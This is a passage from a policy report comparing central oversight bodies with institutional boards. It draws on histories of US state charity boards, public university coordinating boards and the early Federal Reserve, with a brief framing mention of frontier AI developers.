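# Dividing Oversight Between a Central Policy Body and the Boards of Individual Institutions

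## What the central body does and what the institutional boards do

Many systems of institutions have two layers of oversight. A central body sets policy, plans or standards for every institution, and each institution also has its own board, such as a university's trustees or a company's directors, which is responsible for that institution alone. American public universities, the Federal Reserve, English hospitals, nuclear power plants and banks all use some version of this arrangement. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, already have directors. People now disagree about what kind of central body should oversee these companies and how much their directors should still decide.

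A "central body" can be either a governing board or a coordinating board. McGuinness (2021), in *State Higher Education Structures and Institutional Accreditation*, makes this distinction for American universities, and it holds well elsewhere. A governing board has legal authority to run an institution, which includes hiring the chief executive, looking after the assets and setting staff policy. A coordinating board plans for the whole system and reviews budgets and proposals, but does not run the institutions. A state can also put all its institutions under a single governing board, with no separate board for each, which centralises oversight but removes the second tier.

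### Arrangements that look similar

A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Both boards belong to the same firm and have no duty towards its competitors, so neither looks after the industry as a whole.

A regulator acting alone gives institutional boards no role in oversight. A food inspector deals with whoever runs the restaurant, and the scheme works the same way whether or not the restaurant has a board. Under divided oversight, the central body relies on the institution's board to do part of the work.

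A head office with subsidiaries is the hardest case to tell apart from divided oversight. The subsidiaries may have their own boards, but the parent company owns the subsidiaries and can usually replace their directors when it likes. Some public university systems come close to this. As McGuinness notes, campuses under a system-wide governing board usually have no separate corporate status, and the system board appoints their chief executives.

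### The powers that someone has to hold

Any such system must assign seven powers. The table shows who usually holds each one. It draws on McGuinness's lists of coordinating and governing functions and on the practice of the American state charity boards described below.

| Power | Central body | Institutional board |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing board members and chief executives | Usually appoints neither | Appoints and evaluates the chief executive; an outside party (a governor, a legislature, shareholders) chooses the board |
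| Approving budgets | Reviews requests and advises whoever supplies the money | Approves spending and manages the assets |
| Admitting or closing institutions | Reviews newcomers and changes of mission, often with the last word left to a legislature | Proposes changes to its own institution |
| Setting standards | Sets those common to the system | Sets internal policy, such as rules for staff |
| Inspecting | Visits and investigates from outside | Watches its own managers |
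| Obtaining information | Requires reports and statistics | Gets reports from the chief executive and passes some of them up |
| Stopping an activity | Can often refuse approval before something starts | Can order its managers to stop at any time |

Power over the chief executive is the best indicator of which kind of central body a system has. For community colleges, McGuinness treats the authority to appoint a college president, or to approve the appointment, as a distinguishing mark of a system governing board. The last row matters because halting something already under way is much harder than refusing permission for something new, and a coordinating board often has no authority to halt it. Refusing a new degree programme or a new asylum is a fairly mild power, because nothing yet depends on either.

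### The general case for and against

The case for two tiers usually starts with local knowledge. Trustees who live near a hospital and oversee no others can learn its particular problems, which a state board overseeing twenty hospitals from the capital probably can't. They can also monitor it all year, while an inspector visits only twice. The central body adds a second check by people who had no part in the decisions under review. Another argument is that a governor who wants to fill the whole system with allies has to replace many boards instead of one.

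Divided oversight also has risks. Each tier may assume that the other is watching, so that neither does. Or both may check the same thing, and the institution has to fill in two sets of forms. After a failure, each can blame the other. A supplier or politician who wants a favour can lobby both bodies, and either may give way.

American states argued all of this out over their asylums, prisons and reform schools, and several of them tried both systems in turn.

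### Inspectors above, trustees below

In 1858 the Massachusetts legislature set up the Special Joint Committee on Public Charitable Institutions. The committee's report, *Massachusetts State Charities* (1859), listed nine institutions under direct state control, seven of them less than five years old. In ten years the annual cost of state charity had risen from about $118,000 to more than $300,000. Nobody had planned the nine institutions as a system. The hospitals for the insane had five trustees each, the reform schools seven, and the almshouses three. The state was paying $2.75 a week to keep some harmless patients in hospitals when an almshouse could have kept them in equal comfort for $1.12, and the committee suspected that some people in the almshouses belonged in a hospital.

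The committee proposed a central board of charities with five unpaid members and a salaried secretary. The board could examine every institution and order the transfer of inmates between them. Otherwise it could only offer "counsel and advice" and appeal to the governor, the courts or the legislature if managers broke the law.

The committee insisted on keeping the trustees. It thought their personal sense of responsibility was "the surest guaranty of wise and careful management" available to the state. It wanted them to be unpaid, drawn from the neighbourhood where possible, and removable only for cause, because it feared that governors might replace them every year for party reasons. It also wanted to abolish the $100 a year paid to almshouse inspectors, because it thought such a low salary mostly attracted minor politicians.

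Massachusetts created its board in 1863. Thirty years later, Craig, Slocum and colleagues, in *History of State Boards* (1893), counted central boards in nineteen of the forty-four states, most of them with powers of supervision and advice. Hart, in *State Boards Of Charities* (1889), reported that the boards of Ohio, Michigan, Minnesota, New Jersey and Connecticut could do little more than demand statistics and investigate abuses. Yet he credited the Ohio board with getting children out of the almshouses, and a New York board inquiry of 1874 with ending the practice of raising children among adult paupers. Hart was speaking for a committee of the boards' own national conference, so these examples come from advocates. They do suggest that an advisory body can be effective by investigating a problem, publishing its findings, and leaving the legislature to act.

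Illinois shows the weakness of this arrangement. Its central board, created in 1869, had to visit each state institution twice a year and report to the governor. *A Report on Charitable and Correctional Institutions* (Garner, 1914), a study for the Illinois legislature, notes that by 1900 fifteen institutions had forty-nine trustees and the central board had five members. The board complained that fifty-four people shared the duty of seeing the institutions properly run, while it had no power to enforce its recommendations. The trustees also did not provide the steady attention that the theory required. They ordinarily met once a quarter and attended irregularly, and sometimes a single trustee controlled an institution for long periods.

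### One board of control

Other states abolished the trustees. Kansas put its charitable institutions under a single board in 1873, Wisconsin did the same with its charities and prisons in 1881, and Iowa followed in 1898. In 1914 Garner listed eleven states where one board of control ran all the charitable, penal and reformatory institutions.

The advocates' main complaint was that local boards had become lobbyists. C. E. Faulkner of Kansas, in a statement that Hart printed alongside the majority's contrary view, recalled that voters in a town with an asylum had judged their legislator by the appropriations he brought home. Trustees pressed their own institution's claims, and legislators trying to identify the greatest need lost faith in all of them. Kinne (1904), in *The Origin, Growth and Development of the Board of Control System*, gave a similar account of Iowa, where he sat on the new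 board. Several institutions had kept lobbyists at every legislative session. Some had diverted funds from their lawful purpose, and trustees living in the institution's town had steered purchases to favoured merchants.

Patronage was another problem. The Conservative (1900), a Nebraska newspaper, complained that service to the party counted for more than knowledge of mental disease in the choice of an asylum's head, and urged Nebraska to copy Iowa. Iowa's earlier experience counts against the claim that having many boards protects a system from politics, because Kinne says the legislature usually chose the trustees after the majority party had agreed on them in caucus. The new law relied on appointment rules instead. The governor appointed three full-time members to the central board for staggered terms, with no more than two from one party, subject to a two-thirds vote of the senate. The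 board chose each institution's chief executive, who chose everyone below. It was a crime for a board member even to suggest a name for one of those lower posts.

Defenders of divided oversight had a good reply about inspection. Craig and colleagues argued that a board that runs an asylum has no power of supervision left "unless an officer can oversee himself". They would let a central body audit accounts and veto proposals, but they objected to its running the asylums, because it would then have to judge its own work.

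Minnesota abolished its charities board when it created a board of control in 1901. In 1907 it set up an unpaid board of visitors to inspect the same institutions, which Garner thought was little more than the old charities board under a new name. Illinois dissolved the trustees of its charitable institutions in 1909 and immediately created a separate Charities Commission to inspect the new managing board. Both states gave up local trustees but kept an outside check. Illinois also provided for a board of local visitors at each institution, but by 1914 only one of these boards had any members. Michigan is the only state Garner found that returned fully to separate boards. It replaced them with two central boards in 1891 and restored them two years later.

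### What the savings were worth

Each side claimed to be cheaper. Iowa's state treasurer, whom Kinne quotes, said operating costs fell 26.9 per cent, or about $371,000, in the board of control's first year, but the board's own president told a national conference in 1902 that the figure was $175,000. Part of the drop would presumably have happened under the trustees too, because the legislature had cut the institutions' support allowances by $100,000 a year just before the board took over.

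Illinois kept better figures. In 1908, when each charitable institution bought its own supplies, average coal prices ranged from $1.24 a ton at a hospital in the south of the state to $4.20 at an infirmary in Chicago. Freight must account for some of that gap, but a legislative committee also found that several institutions had no scales and so couldn't check whether they had received the coal they paid for. After four years of central management, the new board's fiscal supervisor calculated a net saving of $418,450, or about 3.3 per cent, against what the same inmates would have cost at 1909 rates, after deducting the board's own expenses. The yearly figures Garner prints show that the whole saving came in 1910 and 1911. In 1912 and 1913 the institutions cost slightly more than they would have at the old rate. Rising food prices may explain this, but the accounts don't prove a large and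 lasting saving.

In *Report of an investigation of the methods of fiscal control*, Wright (1911), a supporter of local boards, compared three states for a private reform association in New York. Indiana gave each institution its own board with full control of its purchases. Iowa had a central board of control. New York had both tiers, with local managers at each charitable institution and a fiscal supervisor in Albany who had to approve their purchases in advance. According to Garner's summary, Wright found that supplies were as cheap in Indiana as in either of the other states, and concluded that any institution with 400 or more inmates could generally buy as well as a central office. He put the yearly cost of supervision at $238,488 in New York, $37,510 in Iowa and $30,000 in Indiana.

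Those totals exaggerate the smaller states' advantage because they held fewer inmates. New York's hospitals for the insane and its prisons held around 38,000 people, and Iowa's entire system about 9,000, so on Garner's population figures the cost per inmate was roughly $6 at most in New York and $4 in Iowa. Wright's account of how the New York system worked is stronger evidence against it than his arithmetic. One superintendent had to ask Albany for permission to replace three lengths of rusted stove pipe, and received it with a warning against such oversights in future. The fiscal supervisor turned down a request for a bottle of ink because it did not give the size. Superintendents spent their days arguing over small purchases and came to leave every responsibility to Albany.

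New York also shows how one power can override the others. The state board of charities formally oversaw medical care in the charitable institutions, but the fiscal supervisor decided how many doctors each could employ, and so he controlled medical care as well. A table of powers like the one above can therefore mislead if the body that controls the budget uses it to decide everything else.

*Developing Budgetary Control in Relation to the State Institutions of Pennsylvania* (Hunt, 1924) quotes Wright asking New York for less central control over buying and more central help with the larger problems, from experts instead of clerks. Wright thought Iowa had "centralized either too much or too little". He also admitted that Indiana had been lucky for many years in the people on its boards, and a design that needs unusually good trustees may not work elsewhere. Hunt, a senior welfare official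 in Pennsylvania, defended that state's trustee system as generally sound but conceded that some boards' abuses had been "notorious".

Critics complained that the mixed systems duplicated work and blurred responsibility. A Massachusetts commission of 1914 counted 136 trustees and commissioners who helped run that state's institutions, and judged economy impossible while authority was so divided. The mixed systems also left gaps in oversight. In Illinois the Charities Commission could inspect asylums but not penitentiaries, so, as Garner pointed out, the prison boards were inspected only by themselves.

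### Four questions for every case

The asylum quarrel raises four questions about any two-tier system: who appoints the institutional board, who can remove it, what the central body can compel, and who controls the money. Iowa's trustees owed their places to a party caucus, and no inspector could have made up for that. A central body may be able to compel a report, a transfer, a purchase order or nothing at all. New York's experience suggests checking who controls the money before examining the formal duties.

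One question is whether the institutions compete. Asylums competed for appropriations, which was enough to turn trustees into lobbyists, but one state owned them all, and none could take another's customers or go bankrupt. Competition for profit gives a board reasons to hide things from the central body and from its rivals. The last question is who acted when something went wrong. Garner and Kinne wrote mostly about coal, butter and patronage, so they provide little evidence on this. It is usually the most important question in the cases that follow, where the failures include deaths in hospital wards and runs on banks.

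## American public universities: coordinating boards and boards of trustees

America's public universities, like its asylums, belonged to the states and lobbied for appropriations. They also competed for students, researchers and prestige, and had more freedom than any asylum. Until the Second World War, most of their boards dealt directly with the governor and the legislature. By 1945, only New York, Kentucky and Oklahoma had a coordinating structure above separate university boards (McGuinness, *State Policy Leadership for the Future*, 2016). A larger group of states had put several universities under one board, for much the same reasons that Iowa merged its asylum boards: lobbying, duplication and corruption.

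### Why growth produced central boards

American colleges had about 1.5 million students before the Second World War. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans to study, helped raise the number to 2.4 million by 1949–50, and by 1969–70 it was 8 million. Teachers' colleges were turning into general universities, large universities were opening branch campuses, and two-year community colleges were spreading. Legislators had to decide which town would get a campus and which university would get a medical school.

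Between 1950 and 1971, twenty-three states created coordinating boards for their public universities. The states modelled them partly on Britain's University Grants Committee, an intermediary between ministers and universities that divided public money among the universities. Many of the American boards could approve or refuse new degree programmes and campuses, but a few could only advise. McGuinness thinks governors and legislators valued the boards as a way to settle disputes between universities before they reached the floor of the legislature.

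Many early coordinating boards gave most of their seats to representatives of the institutions they coordinated. By the late 1960s, states had found that these boards could not settle conflicts over missions or prevent duplication, so they gave most seats to lay members appointed by the governor. In 1972, twenty-seven states had coordinating boards, nineteen had consolidated governing boards, and four relied on voluntary cooperation.

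That year Congress tried to impose more order by requiring each state that wanted certain grants to name one body to plan for all education after high school, including private colleges. At least half of the existing state agencies did not meet the requirements. Several states set up new commissions, but the planning money lasted only two or three years, and few of the commissions had much influence after it stopped.

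### Three models

The simplest model is a single governing board with no boards below it. Nevada's voters elect a Board of Regents that governs every public college in the state. Virginia uses a second model, in which a State Council coordinates universities that each have their own governing board. Florida has used a third model since 2003, in which a central governing board sits above a local board at each university, and both boards have some authority to run the university.

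*An Analysis of State Postsecondary Governance Structures* (Fulton, 2019) counted twenty states with a single coordinating board or agency and eight with a single governing board. Another nineteen, including California and Florida, had one or more boards for major systems but none for the whole state. Delaware and New Jersey had only administrative agencies, and Michigan had no statewide body. The Education Commission of the States, the policy group that published Fulton's guide, gives the same totals of twenty and eight in its fifty-state comparison.

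These totals leave out changes made in 2019 and later. The more recent *FY25 Year in Review* (2025) from SHEEO, the association of state higher education executives, counts 37 coordinating or policy boards and 25 governing boards among the association's members, but one state can supply several boards. A board can also fit both categories. Kansas's regents, for example, govern the state universities but only coordinate the community colleges, which have local boards.

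### California's bargain

In 1955, a bill in the California Senate proposed one new four-year campus. By the time it had passed committee and the full Senate, it proposed nineteen, according to *The Master Plan at 50* (2010), a history by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan advisers. University leaders saw that legislators would soon impose some kind of control, so they negotiated the 1960 Master Plan largely among themselves to prevent it. Clark Kerr, president of the University of California, said openly that they wanted a plan of their own and "wanted to keep it within our control".

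The plan gave each of three public systems a separate job. The University of California would concentrate on research and doctorates and admit the top eighth of high-school graduates. The state colleges, now California State University, would teach up to the master's level. Community colleges would be open to any adult who could benefit and would send many students on to the universities after two years. Each university system kept its own governing board, so each board in California's second tier oversees many campuses rather than a single university.

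The plan proposed a Coordinating Council above them with twelve members, nine from the public systems and three from private colleges. The legislature added three members to represent the general public, and later some more. The council could advise on budgets and recommend sites for new campuses. The legislature also said it intended to authorise no new campus without the council's recommendation, but it remained free to change its mind.

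The arrangement worked well in the 1960s. Enrolment grew faster than the planners expected, so no system needed to take students from another. The council's own favourable review in 1966 is weak evidence, but the Legislative Analyst's Office reached the same view more than forty years later.

By 1971 a joint legislative committee was complaining that California had no comprehensive state plan and no process for making one. It blamed the universities' dominance of the council. In 1973 the legislature replaced the council with the California Postsecondary Education Commission, which had a majority of public members, a stronger duty to plan and the power to require certain information. The commission could still only advise on budgets, programmes and campuses.

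The new commission soon faced a harder problem than the old council had. The 1960 division of territory had suited everyone while there were too many students, but in the late 1970s the number of high-school graduates levelled off and then fell. Universities with empty places now had a reason to break the division, and they began recruiting freshmen who might otherwise have started at a community college. Many community colleges kept up their enrollment with recreation and remedial courses. Transfers declined, and one commission study found that only about 22 per cent of students who took transferable courses eventually moved to a public university.

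### How the universities went round the commission

California's universities did not need the commission's consent for most of what they wanted. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2009) described the commission's review of new programmes as advisory and, because of its workload, limited to certain proposals. A university system could often act on its own, and when it needed a change in the law or extra money, it could ask the legislature directly.

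The law school at the University of California, Irvine, illustrates the first route. In 2007 the commission objected that the state did not need more lawyers, that the cost was unjustified and that the school would duplicate others. The regents voted unanimously, and without debate, to override the objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC regents give go-ahead to law school*. The commission may have been wrong about the demand for lawyers, but the regents did not have to show this. Two years later the university changed its admissions rules without state approval, almost doubling the pool of applicants it would consider and increasing its overlap with California State University.

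California State University used the second route. Doctorates were supposed to be mainly the University of California's responsibility, but in 2005 the legislature let California State offer them in education. California State then sought permission to offer a doctorate in nursing, because the national association of nursing colleges wanted to raise the qualification for advanced practice.

Local politicians also appealed to the legislature. New campuses at Monterey Bay and Merced were built in thinly populated areas, far from the cities where most growth in school-leavers was expected. In 2010 nearly half their capacity was unused, while campuses elsewhere were turning students away. New campuses take time to fill, so the empty places don't prove that the sites were poorly chosen. But the National Center for Public Policy and Higher Education, a research group, concluded that local influence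 had filled the gap left by weak state planning.

Even the commission's power to obtain information took years to enforce. A 1999 law required all three public systems to supply student records, but the two university systems did not begin doing so until the mid-2000s.

Because the commission was weak, it grew weaker over time. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving Higher Education Oversight* (2012) describes how policymakers ignored the commission's recommendations, which made it hard to attract effective leaders. Its state funding fell by more than 60 per cent after inflation between 2001–02 and 2009–10, while legislators kept giving it extra reports to write. Its two jobs also conflicted, because it needed good relations with the universities to coordinate them but was supposed to criticise them in its independent analysis. In 2008 the legislature listed four priorities for the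 commission and left out planning and budget advice. By then most people valued it chiefly for its data.

### The veto and the search for a replacement

In 2011 Governor Jerry Brown proposed abolishing the commission. His budget proposal, quoted in Inside Higher Ed, dismissed its functions as "either advisory in nature" or work that other agencies could do. The legislature rejected the proposal, so Brown used his line-item veto to remove the commission's $1.8 million in funding (Assembly Budget Committee, 2012). The commission closed that November, though it still existed in law. The state's finance department put the cost of closing it at about $850,000, nearly half of the first year's saving.

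The universities took over some of the commission's work. The commission had chosen the benchmark universities for executive pay by a method agreed with state officials, but California State University's trustees began revising their own comparison group by a different method. The public systems also took control of the combined student records and required outside analysts to get their permission before using unpublished data. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought it a potential conflict of interest for universities to decide who could study their performance. So the commission, though weak, had been useful in protecting access to evidence that the universities did not control.

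Brown vetoed a bill for a replacement agency in 2015. Higher Ed Dive reported that college leaders supported parts of the bill, while critics wanted the agency's duties handled locally. *Coordinating California's Higher Education System* (2019), a Public Policy Institute of California report, noted that his successor, Gavin Newsom, planned to bring back a coordinating body. A 2019–20 bill in the California Legislature to create a commission of five public members with experience in higher education failed, as did a later attempt. According to the findings attached to a bill in the California Legislature (2023), the voting seats held by the public systems weakened both the council of 1960 and the commission that replaced it.

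In 2025 the state finally created the California Education Interagency Council. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Mike Fong, told a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that its members would be the heads of the school, higher education, workforce and labour agencies, along with the association of independent colleges. Under California Government Code *§ 11903* (2025), a member can send a deputy who reports directly to them. The new council looks more like the council of 1960 than the body of public members proposed in 2019, because leaders of the institutions again sit on the body meant to coordinate them.

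The new council is also small. The agency that houses it had asked for $5 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2025). The 2025 budget provided $1.5 million, and the council was expected to need more, according to the legislature's analysis in *AB 1098 (Fong)* (2025). The Campaign for College Opportunity's *California's 2026-27 Budget Strengthens Higher Education Investments That Expand Opportunity for Students* reports that the latest budget makes the $1.5 million permanent, which is less, even before inflation, than the sum Brown vetoed in 2011. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested funding the council for only three years, and one of its analysts told a hearing, also transcribed by CalMatters, that two existing bodies already did many of the council's tasks.

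Fong also told legislators that California was the only state without a statewide coordinating body. The 2023 bill described California as one of two such states. Both claims must depend on a loose definition, because by Fulton's count twenty-two states have no single statewide coordinating or governing board.

### Florida abolishes its regents and then replaces them

Florida's central board, the Board of Regents, governed all the state universities until 2001. It had resisted new professional schools that legislators wanted, including a medical school at Florida State University, which the legislature approved anyway in 2000. The next year, the legislature replaced the regents with a separate board of trustees at each university, appointed by Governor Jeb Bush, under a new state board responsible for education at every level.

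Bob Graham, a United States senator and former governor, led a campaign to reverse the change by amending the state constitution, and voters approved his amendment in November 2002. The amendment kept the local trustees but put a Board of Governors above them to manage the whole university system. The governor appoints fourteen of the board's seventeen members, for staggered seven-year terms. Each university has thirteen trustees. The governor chooses six, the Board of Governors chooses five, and the other two are the leaders of the faculty and the student body.

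Graham's amendment made the central board much harder to abolish, because legislators could no longer do it with an ordinary law. But it left open who controlled the money, and Graham and others went to court to argue that the Board of Governors should now set tuition instead of the legislature. In 2013 the Florida Supreme Court ruled for the legislature.

Florida's Board of Governors can veto a local board's choice of president, a power California's commission never had. In 2025 the University of Florida's trustees voted unanimously to appoint Santa Ono, formerly president of the University of Michigan. Conservative politicians attacked his past support for diversity programmes, and the Board of Governors rejected him by ten votes to six. One can read the rejection as a useful second check or as political interference in a decision that belonged to the trustees. It shows that two boards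 can disagree even when the same governor appoints most of one and nearly half of the other.

### Tennessee moves power in both directions

A 2016 Tennessee law allowed six universities to leave the Tennessee Board of Regents, a consolidated board, and set up their own boards of trustees. Fulton (2017), in *Shaking Up the Decision-Making Channels in Postsecondary Education*, reports that some of the universities had pushed for more autonomy. The governor argued that the regents could then concentrate on the 13 community colleges and 27 technical colleges they still governed. The law also strengthened central coordination by giving the Tennessee Higher Education Commission, the state's coordinating board, a larger role across the whole system.

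The legislature decided how much money the universities received and could still dismiss the separate boards responsible for managing it. In 2024 legislators removed every trustee of Tennessee State University, a historically Black institution, after audits criticised its finances, and the governor appointed replacements. The university's defenders answered that the state had underfunded it for decades. A 2023 federal estimate put the shortfall at about $2.1 billion.

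Other states have moved in different directions. Connecticut's 2011 budget abolished its coordinating agency and put the state universities, community colleges and an online college under one board, leaving the University of Connecticut separate. West Virginia exempted a group of universities from several kinds of central oversight in 2017. These changes don't suggest that states are converging on a best design. As McGuinness observes, states tend to rearrange their boards in hard economic times, when they have a motive to save money or appear to be saving it.

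### Texas gives both tiers more power

Texas first created a statewide coordinating board in 1955. Its public universities also have boards of regents, whose voting members the governor appoints. Senate Bill 37, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, increased the power of both tiers over the faculty. Regents must now review the general education courses that all students take, and they have more control over senior academic appointments and the councils through which professors advise on university policy. The law also created an ombudsman's office within the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board to investigate complaints that a university has broken certain state laws. The governor chooses the official who leads it.

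Supporters of the law say that regents answer to the public for what universities teach, so they should be able to supervise it. Opponents say that it lets politicians decide what professors may teach. The change to the coordinating board is more relevant to this report, because a body set up to plan now also houses an investigator of individual complaints.

Texas is an advanced case of a trend McGuinness described nearly a decade earlier. Legislatures frustrated with local boards were giving coordinating boards new duties over the curriculum and faculty workloads, which brought the coordinating boards into conflict with university leaders. Governors in several states had also gained control over appointing the coordinating board's chief executive. A governor is more likely to listen to an official he chose, but that official loses the universities' trust and probably leaves when the next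 governor arrives.

### What the quantitative studies show

Several researchers have compared larger numbers of universities to see whether they generally do better with strong or weak central boards, which case histories can't show. Knott and Payne (2004), in *The Impact of State Governance Structures on Management and Performance of Public Organizations*, classified states by how centralised their higher education boards were and how much regulatory power they had, then compared the resources and productivity of public universities, including their research publications. Resources and productivity both tended to be higher where the statewide board was more decentralised and had fewer regulatory powers.

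This finding supports the universities' case for independence, but the comparison is mostly between states, because governing structures rarely change. A state may have a weak central board because its rich and famous university was strong enough to resist a powerful board. In that case, the university's prestige would explain both the money and the weak board. Publications also measure what universities like to produce. California's commission wanted smoother transfers and fewer duplicate programmes, and a university could do badly on both while publishing a great deal.

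In *Governmental Structure, Trustee Selection, and Public University Prices and Spending: Multiple Means to Similar Ends*, Lowry (2001) found that what public universities charged and spent was related both to the state's governing structure and to how it selected trustees. In his interpretation, politicians can influence a university through a central board or through their choice of trustees, so a study that looks only at the central board will miss part of their control. Lowry's comparison has the same weakness as Knott and Payne's, since states that care about low tuition may choose both their boards and their prices accordingly.

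Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2010) went furthest towards identifying a cause. In *The Governance and Performance of Universities*, they used surveys to build indices of university autonomy and competition in Europe and the United States. Both indices rose with research output. But good universities might win more autonomy because they are good, so the researchers looked for changes in American universities' spending that came from politics and were unrelated to recent performance. For example, when a legislator joins an appropriations committee, universities in the area that legislator represents may get more money whether or not their research has improved.

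Over three decades this extra money produced more patents and publications at universities that had more autonomy and faced more competition. *Why Reform Europe's Universities?*, a 2007 policy brief by the same authors, had earlier estimated that a university's control over its own budget doubled the effect of additional money on its research performance.

The American study gives good evidence about the effect of money, because politics led to funding increases almost by accident, but weaker evidence about the effect of autonomy, which was not granted that way. Autonomous universities may have used the money better because they already had better researchers or managers, so a state that frees a struggling university from its central board may not get the same result. The study also covers only competition for research and the grants that pay for it. When California's colleges competed for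 a shrinking number of students, some filled their places with leisure courses.

### How each model tends to fail

*Higher Education Governance* (2012), a North Dakota Legislative Council paper for legislators, reprints lists of strengths and weaknesses drawn up by staff of the Ohio Board of Regents, itself a coordinating board. In their view, a consolidated governing board can respond slowly to employers, grow into a large bureaucracy and let politicians interfere in small campus matters. It may also become so busy with its own institutions that it neglects the state's wider needs. Coordinating boards suffer from local lobbying, depend on institutions' voluntary cooperation and look powerless when they can't get agreement. These are the judgements of one board's staff, but California's history closely fits the weaknesses they list for coordinating boards.

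McGuinness adds that a consolidated board cannot be an impartial judge when its universities compete with community colleges for money, because it is responsible for those universities and has to argue for their interests. Better management would not solve this problem. In 1972, twelve of the nineteen consolidated boards governed only four-year institutions. Craig and colleagues had made a similar objection about the asylums.

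When a state has boards at both levels, both can claim authority over the same decision. Florida's constitution, for example, makes the Board of Governors responsible for the whole university system and a board of trustees responsible for each university. The boards can cooperate for years without settling how this divides their authority, and the question may come up only when they disagree about a university president.

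### What reformers say a central board needs

In 2005 the National Center for Public Policy and Higher Education set out what a state needed from a central body, and McGuinness still endorsed most of its list in 2016. The body must be strong enough to resist pressure from politicians and universities. It needs measurable goals that the state's leaders support, staff who can analyse performance, and some influence over where the money goes. McGuinness thinks states most often fail to meet the last requirement. Different people usually set appropriations, tuition and student aid, on different timetables. Governors' budget offices also now have their own experts, and may use a coordinating board's data while ignoring the recommendations of its lay members.

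California's Legislative Analyst's Office wanted similar reforms. Its *LAO Recommendations on Governor's Proposal to Eliminate CPEC* (2011) called for a commission independent of the governor and legislature and more independent of the universities, with a new appointment process and better student data. A year later the office added that any new body should have a few clear duties, and suggested giving it a stronger role in decisions about buildings. The office would have left programmes to the institutional boards in the long run and held them responsible for results such as graduation and employment.

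In 2005, Virginia passed a law that gave universities more autonomy in return for commitments to state goals. Universities that missed their targets could lose that autonomy. Transfers from community colleges to four-year institutions doubled between 2005–06 and 2009–10. California's Legislative Analyst's Office presented this as an early result of the law, though a recession in the same years might also have led more students to start at community colleges.

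McGuinness doubts that one agency can do everything states have asked of it. He would separate long-term policy leadership from the administration of student aid and from the governing of universities, because daily regulation tends to crowd out planning. He also thinks a board's plan has more influence if the governor and legislators help make it, though their involvement is hard to reconcile with the demand for independence. California's commission was independent enough to oppose a law school, but it had no ally willing to make the regents heed its advice.

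## The Federal Reserve Board and the twelve Reserve Bank boards

California's commission could advise the universities but rarely stop them. In the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, the Federal Reserve Board had more power from the start because the Reserve Bank boards needed its approval for some of their most important decisions. For two decades, though, the two sides disagreed about whether the Federal Reserve Board could only reject a Reserve Bank's decision or could also impose its own.

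### The compromise of 1913

The San Francisco Fed (2011) describes the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 as a compromise between those who wanted a central bank on the European model and those who wanted a looser set of regional banks that could respond to local needs for credit. Congress created a Federal Reserve Board in Washington and twelve Reserve Banks, each serving its own district. Commercial banks that joined the system, known as member banks, had to buy shares in their local Reserve Bank. The shares paid a limited dividend and the member banks could not sell them, so the Reserve Banks had little reason to seek profits or compete with one another for customers.

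Nine directors oversee each Reserve Bank. The member banks elect three Class A directors, usually bankers, to represent them. They also elect three Class B directors, who in 1913 had to work in farming, commerce or industry. The Federal Reserve Board appoints three Class C directors to represent the public, and each year it names one of them as chair and another as deputy chair. Member banks therefore choose six of the nine directors but not the chair.

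The president chose five of the seven original members of the Board in Washington. The Treasury secretary and the official who supervised national banks held the other two seats. The directors of a Reserve Bank could hire its chief executive without asking the Board, though the Board had to approve his salary. The directors could also buy and sell government securities largely on their own judgement.

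Setting the discount rate, the interest rate a Reserve Bank charges on loans to commercial banks, required both tiers. In 1913 this rate was the system's main tool for making credit cheaper or more expensive. According to Time magazine, local bankers had wanted the regional banks to set it, while William Jennings Bryan and his Democrats had wanted a central institution to set it. The Act told each Reserve Bank to establish its rate "subject to review and determination of the Federal Reserve Board". The word "review" suggests that the directors choose a rate and the Board can reject it, but "determination" suggests that the Board can choose the rate itself.

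### Three quarrels

The Board and the Reserve Banks fought over smaller matters first. In January 1916 the Board announced that it would no longer authorise joint meetings of the Reserve Banks' chief executives or approve the expenses, and two of the chief executives resigned in anger. The chief executives continued to coordinate anyway. In 1922 Benjamin Strong, who ran the New York bank, encouraged the Reserve Banks to form a committee, with him as chairman, to organise their purchases of government securities.

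By the summer of 1927 Strong wanted lower rates across the country, partly to help Britain keep its gold. Several Reserve Banks cut their discount rates to 3½ per cent, but Chicago's directors saw no local reason to follow and kept theirs at 4. The Board asked them to reconsider. In early August its governor, Daniel Crissinger, was "very much disturbed" to find the request reported in the Wall Street Journal (Federal Reserve Board, 1927). In September the Board voted four to three to impose the lower rate on Chicago. Crissinger resigned soon afterwards, while bankers and lawyers were still arguing over whether he had been "domineering". He told Time that the dispute had nothing to do with his resignation.

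Two years later the Board resisted a change. From February 1929 the New York bank's directors voted repeatedly to raise their rate from 5 to 6 per cent, because they thought more expensive credit would restrain speculation in shares. The Board refused each time. It preferred to warn banks against lending to speculators, which it hoped would spare farmers and businesses the higher rate. It gave way in August, two months before the crash. Economists still disagree about whether an earlier increase would have prevented the crash or just brought on the recession sooner. Either policy might have been defensible, but for six months the New York bank could not raise its rate and there was little sign that the Board's warnings were working.

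The quarrel of March 1933 was more dangerous. Depositors and foreigners were withdrawing gold from New York so fast that its Reserve Bank could no longer meet its legal minimum gold reserve. The Chicago Reserve Bank had gold to spare and had been lending some to New York, but it now refused to lend more. Its directors had a duty to their own district, where banks were also under strain. The Board had the legal power to compel such a loan if five members agreed, but did not use it. New York and Illinois closed their banks on 4 March, and President Roosevelt closed the rest of the country's two days later. A loan from Chicago probably wouldn't have stopped a run on that scale, but the refusal showed that the twelve banks' gold did not work as a single national reserve in a crisis.

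### Two policies in one state

Those episodes can't show how much harm a bad regional decision did, because nobody knows what would have happened under a different one. Mississippi provides something close to a test, because in 1913 the system's organisers split the state about evenly between the Reserve Banks of Atlanta (the southern half) and St. Louis (the northern half). *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression* (Richardson and Troost, 2009) compares what happened on each side of the border when the two Reserve Banks responded differently to the same panic.

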